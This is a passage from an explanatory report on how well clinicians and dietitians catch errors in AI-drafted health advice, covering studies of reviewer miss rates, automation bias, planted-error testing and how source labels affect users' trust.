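|---|---|
| Assessment | Woman, 64, 165 cm, 72 kg, weight steady. Type 2 diabetes, kidney disease stage 3b. Blood test of 24 August: eGFR 38, potassium 4.6. Takes lisinopril and metformin. No allergies. I confirmed these details by phone. |
| Diagnosis | Protein intake too high for her kidney disease, related to never having had advice on amounts, as shown by a food record averaging 92 g a day. |
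| Intervention | Targets: 1,800 kcal (KDOQI), 58 g protein and under 2 g sodium (KDIGO 2024). The draft stated 1,800 kcal but provided 1,530, with 90 g protein. Monday now provides 1,798 kcal and 59 g. I corrected the other six days to the same targets and replaced Thursday's salmon with dal. No potassium restriction. No potassium-based salt substitute. |
| Medicine | Metformin 2,000 mg a day was too high for eGFR 38. Her doctor reduced it to 1,000 mg before release. |
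| Monitoring and evaluation | Weekly weight. Blood tests in three months. Food record in four weeks, to see whether protein has fallen to about 58 g. |
| Decision | Approved for this person only. Review again if her weight, blood results or medicines change. |

The note includes the draft's errors as well as the corrections, so the operator can see what its model gets wrong. The last monitoring entry repeats the measurement that the diagnosis was based on. If the next food record still averages 90 grams, the plan hasn't worked, even if its totals were accurate.

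### MAI-DIET: fixed rules for the arithmetic

An operator can avoid most calculation errors by not using a language model for calculations. Divanis, Foscolou and colleagues (2026) describe a Greek system that works this way, MAI-DIET, in *Clinician–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration for Mediterranean Meal-Plan Generation*. They built it around 239 recipes that dietitians had chosen. Claude Opus 4.7 turned the recipe texts into database entries, flagged doubtful food matches and started the planning program when an operator asked. It didn't invent dishes, choose meals or add up nutrients. The researchers, including the two lead dietitians, reviewed the recipes and the food matches.

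A reviewer can trace every number to an ingredient. One bean stew contains 400 grams of tomatoes. The database gives 18.8 calories and 14.8 milligrams of vitamin C per 100 grams, so the tomatoes contribute 75.2 calories and 59.2 milligrams of vitamin C. Long simmering destroys about half of the vitamin, so the program records 29.6 milligrams.

To write a plan, the program estimates the person's energy needs, scales the recipes, removes those with a declared allergen and picks one for each meal. It then checks each day's energy and fat, and replaces a meal if the day is outside the permitted range. For someone maintaining their weight, the permitted energy range is 88% to 112% of the target. The draft for the woman with kidney disease would have failed, at 85%. The same inputs always produce the same plan, so a reviewer can repeat the calculation.

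The team produced six 28-day plans for invented healthy adults aged 28 to 35, with targets from 1,600 to 2,600 calories. All 168 days were within the energy range. When the researchers recalculated 25 recipes with a separate program, all 100 values they compared matched. But sodium was up to 36.3% too high in the larger plans, and calcium was 17.5% too low in the smallest. The program calculated both amounts correctly but didn't fix them, because it has no upper limit for sodium or lower limit for calcium when it picks recipes.

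Next, 103 Greek health professionals, including physicians, pharmacists, nurses and dietitians, each rated one plan. The average score was 3.84 out of 5. The researchers had decided in advance that an item would pass if at least 70% of raters gave it a 4 or 5. The item on meeting the energy target passed, at 81.6%. Only 57.3% of raters would use the plan in their practice. Agreement was lowest, at 54.4%, on whether the plan would work in real life, which a reviewer needs a conversation to check.

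Divanis and colleagues compared MAI-DIET only with plans that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote directly, not with dietitians' plans. Claude repeated an earlier day's whole menu on 21 of 168 days, and MAI-DIET never did. The energy in Claude's plans also varied more from day to day, but nobody recalculated Claude's own energy figures, so the comparison can't show which system's plans were more accurate. Nobody has yet followed one of MAI-DIET's diets in a study.

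Fixed rules also can't correct a target that is wrong for the person. Protein stayed close to 20% of energy in every MAI-DIET plan, which is reasonable for the healthy adults the system was designed for. In an 1,800-calorie plan, 20% is 90 grams, the amount the dietitian had to correct for the woman with kidney disease.

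## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

The dietitian in the previous section caught both the excess protein and the metformin dose. In experiments, real clinicians often miss errors this serious, and some of their edits make a sound draft worse. Sign-off makes released content more accurate only if reviewers remove more errors than they add.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues ran the most direct test, which npj Digital Medicine published in 2025. In a simulation, they gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply to review and edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

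- One had a typing error in the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, as a stomach bug.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each error adequately.

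Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged. That means at least four others edited each draft but left the error in, so frequent edits aren't evidence that reviewers are finding errors. The physicians' confidence isn't good evidence either, since 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Software could have caught the first two errors by checking the medicine's name against a list and the vaccine advice against the current guidance. The other two drafts left out a diagnosis. The reply about stomach bugs may have described them accurately, so a reviewer could find the problem only by reading the child's symptoms and thinking of diabetes, as five of the 20 reviewers did.

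With 20 physicians, a miss rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 85%, and four errors can't represent everything that goes wrong in AI drafts. The physicians may also have been less careful than usual, because they didn't know the patients and nobody would be harmed if they pressed "send" too soon.

Reviewers could also do worse in ordinary use than in this study. More than a fifth of the study's drafts were faulty, but the share should be much smaller outside the study, and Biro and colleagues suspect that physicians' attention slips when most drafts are fine. Every physician worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves.

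### What reviewers changed in g-AMIE's drafts

Google's g-AMIE study tested a whole consultation, from the first question to the approved message. g-AMIE is a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE that questions patients but may not give them a diagnosis or personal advice. A second program checks each reply and rewrites any that breaks this rule. After the conversation, g-AMIE writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a likely diagnosis and next steps. A physician has to approve the message before the patient gets it.

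Vedadi and colleagues designed the review screen with ten outpatient physicians. It shows the conversation, the draft message, and the note, which has four parts: what the patient reported, what someone measured or observed, the likely diagnoses, and the plan. The physician can edit the note and the message before either approving the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases, going through each case once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three were barred from giving advice. Twenty experienced physicians reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had written them. Nineteen other physicians then rated the notes and messages before and after the edits.

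The reviewers approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases (56 of 60). They approved the early-career physicians' messages in 80%. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation, but the consultation times come from an earlier study, so this is a rough estimate.

The reviewers' edits improved four of the 60 diagnoses, worsened 13 (21.7%) and made no difference to 43. The edits therefore failed to improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of cases, which matches the approval rate only by coincidence.

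They did better on other parts of the drafts, improving the follow-up advice and consistently correcting details that g-AMIE had made up. But their edits also tended to make the recommended tests worse, and the raters found no significant overall improvement in the diagnoses or plans. In 43.3% of cases, the raters thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately.

One likely reason is that g-AMIE's diagnoses were already good. Its first choice was correct in 81.7% of cases, according to an automated check, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians. The reviewers improved those physicians' diagnoses in 20% of cases. The better a draft is, the more likely a change is to damage it. Vedadi and colleagues also point out that the reviewers had no training in this task and couldn't contact the patient. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employs its authors,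 and a result in which physicians make the chatbot's diagnoses worse makes the product look good.

A later study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), used real patients but didn't test sign-off. In it, 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every chat live and could interrupt it if the patient seemed at risk. No chat met the criteria for stopping, though with 100 chats the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

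AMIE told these patients about possible diagnoses directly, and the supervising physician corrected any errors with them afterwards. This oversight takes up a physician's time for the whole of every chat, which g-AMIE was designed to avoid. Nobody in the study approved or edited a draft, so the study can't show whether the 2025 result would hold in a clinic.

### How much editing a draft needs

Reviewers who have to rewrite most of a draft have less time to look for errors in it. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much rewriting drafts need, using messages from a rural health system connected with Dartmouth College. They had 146,000 exchanges involving 10,105 patients and used nearly all of them to train models. The tests used three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages.

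For each message, a small language model compared an AI draft with a clinician's reply. It estimated how much of the draft the clinician would have to delete and how much text they would have to add. The researchers combined the two estimates into one score, which they interpret as the share of editing the draft saves.

On the set of 100, the best commercial model was Gemini 2.5 Pro when given instructions about what good replies contain. About 20% of the content in its drafts matched the clinicians' replies, and the drafts covered 43% of what the clinicians wrote. Its combined score was 0.26, which corresponds to a 26% reduction in editing.

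When the researchers used another clinician's reply as the draft, the score was 0.24. Two competent clinicians can evidently answer the same patient very differently, so a low score doesn't mean that a draft is wrong, and an operator can't use the number of edits to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medicines in 30%, but drafts from the smaller models, without special instructions, included such questions only 2% and 5% of the time. This difference does matter for safety. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking an acid reflux drug and had constant nausea. The draft suggested adjusting her diet, but the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

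The Dartmouth article also says that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply, but the researchers haven't yet timed anyone. Evidence from live use suggests small time savings at best. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians at NYU saved about 20 seconds per reply, which extra reviewing and editing might cancel out. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts, reports that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of them.

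At Ohio State University, six primary care physicians tried a drafting tool based on GPT-3.5 in 2023 and 2024. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, 2025) reports that two left early and the other four voted against adopting it, partly because reviewing and editing the drafts took more mental effort. Newer models probably write better drafts, but an operator that introduces drafts to save its specialists time should measure how long they spend on them, including the ones they throw away.

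### Trials of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security, divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. The physicians who overlooked the blood clot and the ketoacidosis made errors of omission.

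Biro and colleagues couldn't separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes because they had no comparison group. A randomised trial can do so by giving two groups the same cases and changing only the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports such a trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

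The group with the altered advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. The statistically adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Because half the cases had unaltered advice, the difference on the cases with altered advice was probably about twice as large. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the scores of those who read the bad advice may have dropped even more.

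Training did not make physicians immune to flawed AI advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant was trained. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, records 50 participants, while the abstract reports 44. Losing six people could affect the result of such a small trial.

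Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from an AI system. When the rating was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated and wasn't a language model, but the result is a reason not to rely on a reviewer's seniority to catch errors.

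### When a citation supports the wrong answer

Showing reviewers each claim beside its source should make errors easier to find, but it can also make a wrong claim more convincing.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026) built CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw CORA's answer with its citations. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

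This is encouraging for physicians who use an assistant. To find out whether physicians improve an assistant's output, however, their final answers have to be compared with CORA's. Rearranging the published counts for all 736 decisions gives the comparison:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |
| Total | 644 | 92 |

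CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, about five points more than the physicians who had seen its answers. The physicians avoided 31 of its 92 errors and missed the other two-thirds, much like the physicians in Biro's study. In another 67 decisions, their final answer was wrong although CORA's was right. In 61 of these, they had started with a wrong answer and didn't adopt CORA's.

These physicians answered multiple-choice questions rather than reviewing drafts, and a reviewer would probably overrule the assistant less often. The questions came from public test sets, so CORA's model may have been trained on some of them. The comparison still shows that a physician can do better with an assistant without improving the assistant's answers.

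Other trials have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one in which physicians with GPT-4 did not consistently outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 70 clinicians and an AI system assessed cases separately, and the system then combined the two assessments. The clinicians did better this way than with conventional resources, but *AI Consilium* reports that the combination wasn't clearly better than AI alone.

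CORA's citations seem to have influenced whether physicians changed their answers. In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it, so the effect of the citations could be smaller than these figures suggest. Even so, an operator shouldn't treat source attribution and specialist review as independent checks. A genuine quotation that supports half of a claim may lead the reviewer to accept the other half. This is another reason to test whether a passage supports a claim before review, and to show the reviewer which part the passage doesn't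 support.

### How many errors remain after review

The number of faulty texts that reach users depends on how many drafts are faulty, how many of those the reviewer misses, and how many sound drafts the reviewer spoils:

> faulty texts released = faulty drafts × share missed + sound drafts × share spoiled

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain an error and a reviewer misses 70% of these errors, slightly more than in Biro's study. If she introduces no new errors, 70 faulty drafts remain, and her review has reduced the error rate from 10% to 7%. If she introduces an error into 1% of the 900 sound drafts, the total rises to 79. If she does so in 3.3% of them, she adds about as many errors as she removes.

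As drafts improve, reviewers can spoil fewer sound ones before the harm cancels the benefit of review. If only 10 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, a reviewer who catches 30% of faulty drafts catches three, and spoiling three of the 990 sound drafts would cancel the benefit. With a good model, reviewers should therefore make only changes they can justify.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether both reviewers miss the same errors. If each misses 70 of 100 errors and their misses are independent, the second catches 30% of the 70 errors the first missed, leaving 49. If both miss the same errors, the second catches nothing new and 70 remain.

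The number of errors missed usually falls between these two extremes, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 50 of the 100 errors are fairly plain, and each reviewer misses 40% of them, while the other 50 are so subtle that everyone misses them. One reviewer still misses 70 errors. After two reviewers, 58 remain, made up of eight plain errors and all 50 subtle ones.

| Review of 1,000 drafts, 100 of them faulty | Faulty texts released |
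|---|---|
| No review | 100 |
| One reviewer who misses 70% | 70 |
| The same reviewer, who also spoils 1% of sound drafts | 79 |
| The same reviewer, who also spoils 5% of sound drafts | 115 |
| Two reviewers with independent misses | 49 |
| Two reviewers, with half of the errors too subtle for both | 58 |
| Two reviewers who miss the same errors | 70 |

The counts from Biro's study allow a rough check of whether physicians miss errors independently. Two physicians picked at random from the 20 would both have missed a given error 41% to 55% of the time, depending on the error, which is close to what we would expect if they did. But the four errors were about equally hard to find, and a model's errors in ordinary use probably vary more in difficulty.

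Two reviewers are less likely to miss the same error if they have different expertise. A pharmacist may notice a dosing error that two dietitians would miss. The second reviewer also shouldn't see the first one's decision, because people may check less carefully when a colleague has already approved the text.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Published miss rates come from other people's drafts and other people's reviewers, so an operator has to measure its own. It can do this by adding known errors to drafts that specialists have found to be sound, then mixing these into the normal queue. The procedure has five steps:

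1. Choose errors like those the model really makes, such as a day's menu that falls 400 calories short, a potassium-rich soup for a kidney patient, or advice for adults extended to everyone. Include omissions, since they are easy to miss.
2. Have another specialist confirm that each one is an error and that the reviewer's screen contains enough information to find it.
3. Tell reviewers that the operator runs such tests, but not which drafts are tests.
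4. Make the software block every test draft from release, whatever the reviewer decides.
5. Record whether the reviewer corrected the error, changed something else, or approved the draft as it was.

The fifth step needs all three outcomes because a reviewer who edits the greeting and leaves the wrong dose hasn't caught anything.

Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the share that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 21% and 40%. If they catch 6 of 20, the likely range is 12% to 54%.

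The frequency of planted errors also matters, because people who see many mistakes may become suspicious. In the Pakistani trial, the group that received errors saw faulty advice in half of its cases. One planted error per 100 drafts is closer to normal work, but testing reviewers on 100 errors would then require 10,000 reviews. The method is therefore slow for judging one dietitian, who would need 167 working days at 60 plans a day, but practical for measuring a team of 20, which would need about eight.

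Planted errors cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of. To find the others and count harmful edits, a specialist has to do a blinded second review of real work. The operator takes a random sample of drafts with their released versions and removes all signs of which is which. The specialist then judges which version is more accurate and safer for that user. An edit was harmful if the original draft was better, and the operator should report harmful edits next to the errors its reviewers corrected. *Trust or Verify?* used similar blinding, and its graders didn't know who had written an answer or which advice that person had received.

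*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, describes a way to measure automation bias by counting how often a person abandons a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. An operator can do this only if reviewers record their own judgement before they see the draft, so the method suits an occasional test better than daily work.

Two blinded reviews of the same drafts can also be used to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose each reviewer finds 30 errors in 1,000 drafts, and nine of these are on both lists. The second reviewer found nine of the first reviewer's 30 errors, or 30%. If she also found 30% of all errors, then the 30 she found imply a total of about 100. Together the reviewers found 51 different errors, so about 49 remain.

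This estimate is too low when both reviewers find the same easy errors. In the example with 50 subtle errors, their lists would share 18 errors, and the calculation would give a total of 50 instead of the true 100. Using planted errors as well shows whether all reviewers miss certain types.

Specialists don't always agree on what counts as an error. In Lee's study, two physicians judged whether AI replies met standards of good communication, with only moderate agreement (kappa 0.55 to 0.59). An operator should have two people judge each disputed edit, and a third decide when they disagree, so that differences in taste aren't counted as harmful edits.

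### What has improved detection

The best evidence for a remedy comes from a 2026 randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on the average of three language models from different families.

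This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it's unclear which of them helped. A health assistant could similarly display a second judge's verdict beside each claim. But the second judge might approve a wrong claim, which could mislead reviewers as the wrong ratings misled the radiologists. An operator should include some wrongly approved claims among its planted errors.

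Reviewers can also make their own decision before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. For a meal plan, the dietitian could write down the main targets and the foods to avoid before opening the draft. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the physicians in the CORA study also answered first and still gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong.

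Explanations of AI output have mixed effects on reviewers. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A leaflet line beside a dose meets that condition because the reviewer only has to compare two numbers, whereas a long paragraph on why a diet suits a patient does not. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

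### Whether a name makes a reviewer more careful

Research on accountability suggests that whether a named sign-off makes reviewers more careful depends on whom they have to answer to.

In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to think hard and question their own judgement when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their decision. People tend to move towards the audience's view if they know it, and to defend their decision if they have already committed to it.

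Skitka, Mosier and Burdick applied this idea to automation in 2000, in an experiment with a simulated flight task. Participants who had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance showed less automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists accountability, the task and the interface among the factors that seem to affect how strong automation bias is.

Putting the dietitian's name under a meal plan meets few of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, because most users can't tell whether a protein target is right and few will ask her how she chose it. Regular audits, in which a senior dietitian picks ten approved plans a week and asks the reviewer to explain them, meet nearly all the conditions, even if users never see a name. Audits are therefore probably a better way to make reviewers careful.

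None of the medical experiments in this section compared named with anonymous reviewers, so they provide no direct evidence that naming reviewers helps them catch errors. The g-AMIE study came closest, because its reviewers were told to act as if they would be responsible for what happened to the patient. The raters still thought that 26 of the 60 messages lacked appropriate edits. The effect of the instruction is unknown because every reviewer received it.

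Accountability can also lead reviewers to make defensive changes. A dietitian who fears blame may add a referral to every plan, which protects her but sends healthy people to appointments they don't need. Adding more urgent care was a common edit in the g-AMIE study. Some of those additions were probably right, but the count alone doesn't show how many were defensive.

An operator could test directly whether reviewers catch more errors when users will see their names. For each plan, it would decide at random whether to show the reviewer's name, tell the reviewer before they open the plan, and plant the same kinds of error in both groups. It would need about 350 planted errors in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the share caught from 30% to 40%. It should also compare harmful edits and unnecessary referrals, because a reviewer who changes more will catch more errors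 even if their judgement is no better.

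## How sources and reviewers' names affect users' trust

Showing a reviewer's name may change whether people follow the advice, even if it doesn't make the review more careful. Citations, a doctor's title and the words "written by AI" may also affect whether people follow it. Operators usually want to raise trust, but more trust helps users only when the advice is right, because someone who trusts a wrong dose is more likely to take it.

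### Trust and justified trust

Trust is a person's willingness to believe advice and act on it. It is justified when it rises for accurate content and falls for inaccurate content. An experiment can measure this by showing people both kinds and comparing their ratings:

> trust gap = average trust in accurate texts − average trust in inaccurate texts

Suppose readers rate their trust in accurate answers at 3.5 out of 5 and in inaccurate ones at 2.5. After the operator adds a badge, the averages rise to 3.9 and 2.9. The gap is still 1.0, so readers are no better at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and they are now more likely to follow inaccurate advice.

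A label can also deserve trust because of the process behind it. If specialist review removes most errors, people are right to prefer reviewed plans even when they can't judge the meals themselves. How much more they should trust those plans depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. In one example in the previous section, a reviewer reduced the share of faulty texts from 10% to 7%. That justifies a small increase in trust, probably much smaller than the increase most people would feel on learning that a dietitian had approved a plan.

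In many experiments on labels, all participants read the same text and only the stated source differs. These experiments can measure whether a label raises or lowers trust, but not whether it makes trust more justified.

### Whether readers notice wrong advice

The best-known study of misplaced trust in medical AI appeared in NEJM AI in 2025. In an earlier version, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions with doctors' answers from an online health service and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and the team classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low.

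In one experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the trustworthiness of the high-accuracy AI answers at 4.26 on average, only 0.2 points above the low-accuracy AI answers (4.06). The doctors' answers averaged 3.85. People were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy AI answers as the doctors' answers.

Some of the low-accuracy answers may not have been very bad. An answer fell into that group even if one physician judged it accurate and the other three chose "maybe". The physicians also knew that AI had written the answers. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, rated the AI's answers and the doctors' answers about equally accurate. The participants' trust may therefore have been less misplaced than the main result suggests.

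Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, used claims that were more clearly false. They showed 405 people in Poland two true and two false health texts. One false text promoted drinking urine as a therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Each participant saw all four texts in the same format, either an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post.

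Format made no significant difference to how credible readers found the true texts. They found the false texts more credible as a chatbot conversation than as an article, and most credible on the forum. The gap in credibility between true and false texts was therefore half as large for the chatbot as for the article, although readers still rated the false chatbot texts below the middle of the scale on average.

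The conversational style may not be the only reason, because the article had a photograph and the forum username suggested that the writer was a health expert. Most participants were young women and the study tested only two false claims, so the results don't show that chatbots make misinformation more believable in general.

In an older experiment, Jung, Walsh-Childers and Kim (*Factors influencing the perceived credibility of diet-nutrition information web sites*) gave 575 students an accurate or inaccurate text about whole grains. The web page appeared to come from either an expert source, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or a personal blog. Students found the site more credible when the text was accurate, but the apparent source made no difference overall.

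Students who knew little about whole grains, however, found the inaccurate text more credible and the accurate text less credible when it carried the CDC name. The drop for the accurate text is odd, and the whole pattern was only borderline significant. Still, these readers are the most likely to depend on an expert's name, and the CDC name may have made it harder for them to tell which text was accurate.

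| What people read | Trust in accurate text | Trust in inaccurate text | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers, source hidden (Shekar and colleagues, scale 1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 0.20 |
| Online article (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, scale 1–5) | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT conversation (same study) | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post (same study) | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |
| Blog, readers with little knowledge (Jung and colleagues, scale 1–7) | 4.64 | 3.64 | 1.00 |
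| CDC website, readers with little knowledge (same study) | 4.25 | 3.91 | 0.34 |

The gaps are comparable only within a study, because the scales and errors differ.

### What the "AI" label does

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two studies with 2,280 participants in total and analysis plans registered in advance. All participants read the same four exchanges, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, acid reflux and agoraphobia (fear of places that seem hard to escape). A third believed that a physician had written the replies, a third that an AI had, and a third that a physician and an AI had worked together. In fact, ChatGPT had drafted every reply, and a physician had edited and checked it.

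Both labels that mentioned AI lowered the ratings for reliability and empathy. The advice seemed equally easy to understand under all three labels. In the second study, which used a representative UK sample, the two AI labels also made people less willing to follow the advice.

The differences were small. In the first study, the AI label lowered reliability ratings by 0.28 standard deviations relative to the physician label. Ignoring ties, a random person from the physician group would give a higher rating than a random person from the AI group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Adding a physician to the AI label didn't reduce the drop, which was 0.29 standard deviations.

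The lower ratings weren't justified for these replies, since the text was the same and a physician had checked it. But participants couldn't know that, and if they had seen AI give bad medical advice before, some caution about an AI label was reasonable.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) tested three sources with 1,502 US adults. Participants read advice from "Nurse Dobson", a licensed nurse replying through a patient portal, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT. For questions about cholesterol and chest pain, average credibility on a 1-to-5 scale was 3.53 for Nurse Dobson, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT, so presenting the AI as a health specialist did not make it more credible.

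The content of the advice mattered about as much as who gave it. For each question, the researchers wrote an expected and an unexpected answer, both of which they considered accurate. The expected answers scored 3.46 and the unexpected ones 3.12. For chest pain, where the unexpected advice was to treat acid reflux instead of going to hospital, the difference was 0.48 points.

Some of that doubt may have been sensible, because the unexpected advice on cholesterol endorsed full-fat dairy, which many dietitians would dispute. The experiment included no advice that the researchers considered wrong, so it can't show whether the nurse's name led people to trust bad advice.

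The result still matters for reviewers, because their corrections can look wrong to users. In the earlier kidney disease example, the dietitian gave a woman with diabetes less chicken and more rice. Without a short explanation, she might reasonably think the dietitian had made a mistake.

A clinician's name won't reassure everyone either. In the same experiment, people who were sceptical of medicine tended to see the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less trustworthy. Both correlations were weak (0.18 and −0.13), so they are of little use for predicting how any one user will react.

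### Why people can prefer AI text and distrust the label

Health professionals preferred the chatbot's reply to the physician's in 78.6% of evaluations in a comparison of replies to 195 online questions, according to *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*. This result is compatible with the lower ratings for AI labels because the two kinds of experiment measure different things. In a blind comparison, evaluators judge different texts without knowing their sources, while in a label experiment only the stated source of the text changes.

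Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) surveyed 142 people, showing them health information written by professionals or a language model, with source labels that were sometimes false. Participants trusted the model's text more than the professionals' text. They also trusted information more when the label named a human professional, regardless of who had written it. A laboratory study with 40 people supported both findings.

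The laboratory team also recorded eye movements, heart activity and skin temperature. A program could use these measurements to distinguish high trust from low trust with 73% accuracy, but an operator couldn't rely on it to decide which users need a warning.

People may prefer the AI's text for reasons that don't make its medical content better. In the 195-question comparison, the chatbot's replies were much longer than the physicians'. Participants in Shekar's study found the AI answers easier to understand, and some of the doctors' answers were full of typing errors.

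Honest labels can cancel out the advantage that AI replies have when people don't know their source. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which AI replies made people feel better understood than human replies did, but not when people believed the replies came from AI. When every reply was labeled correctly, people felt equally understood by both. The experiment was about emotional support, so the result could be different for advice on doses and diets.

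An operator shouldn't take either effect as evidence of a text's quality. Readers in a blind test may rate it highly only because it is well written, and low ratings after disclosure may have nothing to do with errors in it.

### "A physician using AI" and "checked and signed"

Users can't tell from the label "a physician using AI" who checked the advice or who is responsible for it. The label could describe a physician who wrote the advice herself and had software correct her grammar, or one who glanced at an AI-written draft before sending it.

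Readers may think less of a doctor who is said to use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated physicians who used AI as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathic, even when the AI did only administrative work. The average trustworthiness rating was 3.88 when AI was not mentioned, 3.66 when the physician used it for administration and 3.61 when the physician used it for treatment. Participants were also less willing to make an appointment with physicians who used AI.

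The label in the second study by Reis and colleagues was closer to specialist review. It described a chatbot whose answers a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented. But it didn't name the doctor, so nobody could look up the doctor's registration, and it didn't include a date or state what the doctor had checked the answer against. The study therefore suggests that adding an unnamed doctor's revision doesn't restore the trust lost by mentioning AI. It is still unknown whether a named sign-off would do better.

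Reis and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more when they were assured that humans would make the decisions. If the dietitian decided whether to release the plan, this is a reason to say so clearly.

Leaving out the AI's part in the work would be risky even without the disclosure rules in the next section. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that people in one study found replies labelled as human less empathic the more they suspected that AI had edited them.

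Lacasse, Leo and colleagues (2012), in *Knowledge of undisclosed corporate authorship (“ghostwriting”) reduces the perceived credibility*, gave 67 experienced nurses a description of an invented antidepressant trial. Nurses who learned that the trial paper was ghostwritten found the research less credible. Users could react similarly when they find out that an operator has presented a dietitian as the author of an AI draft.

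### Whether people read citations or just count them

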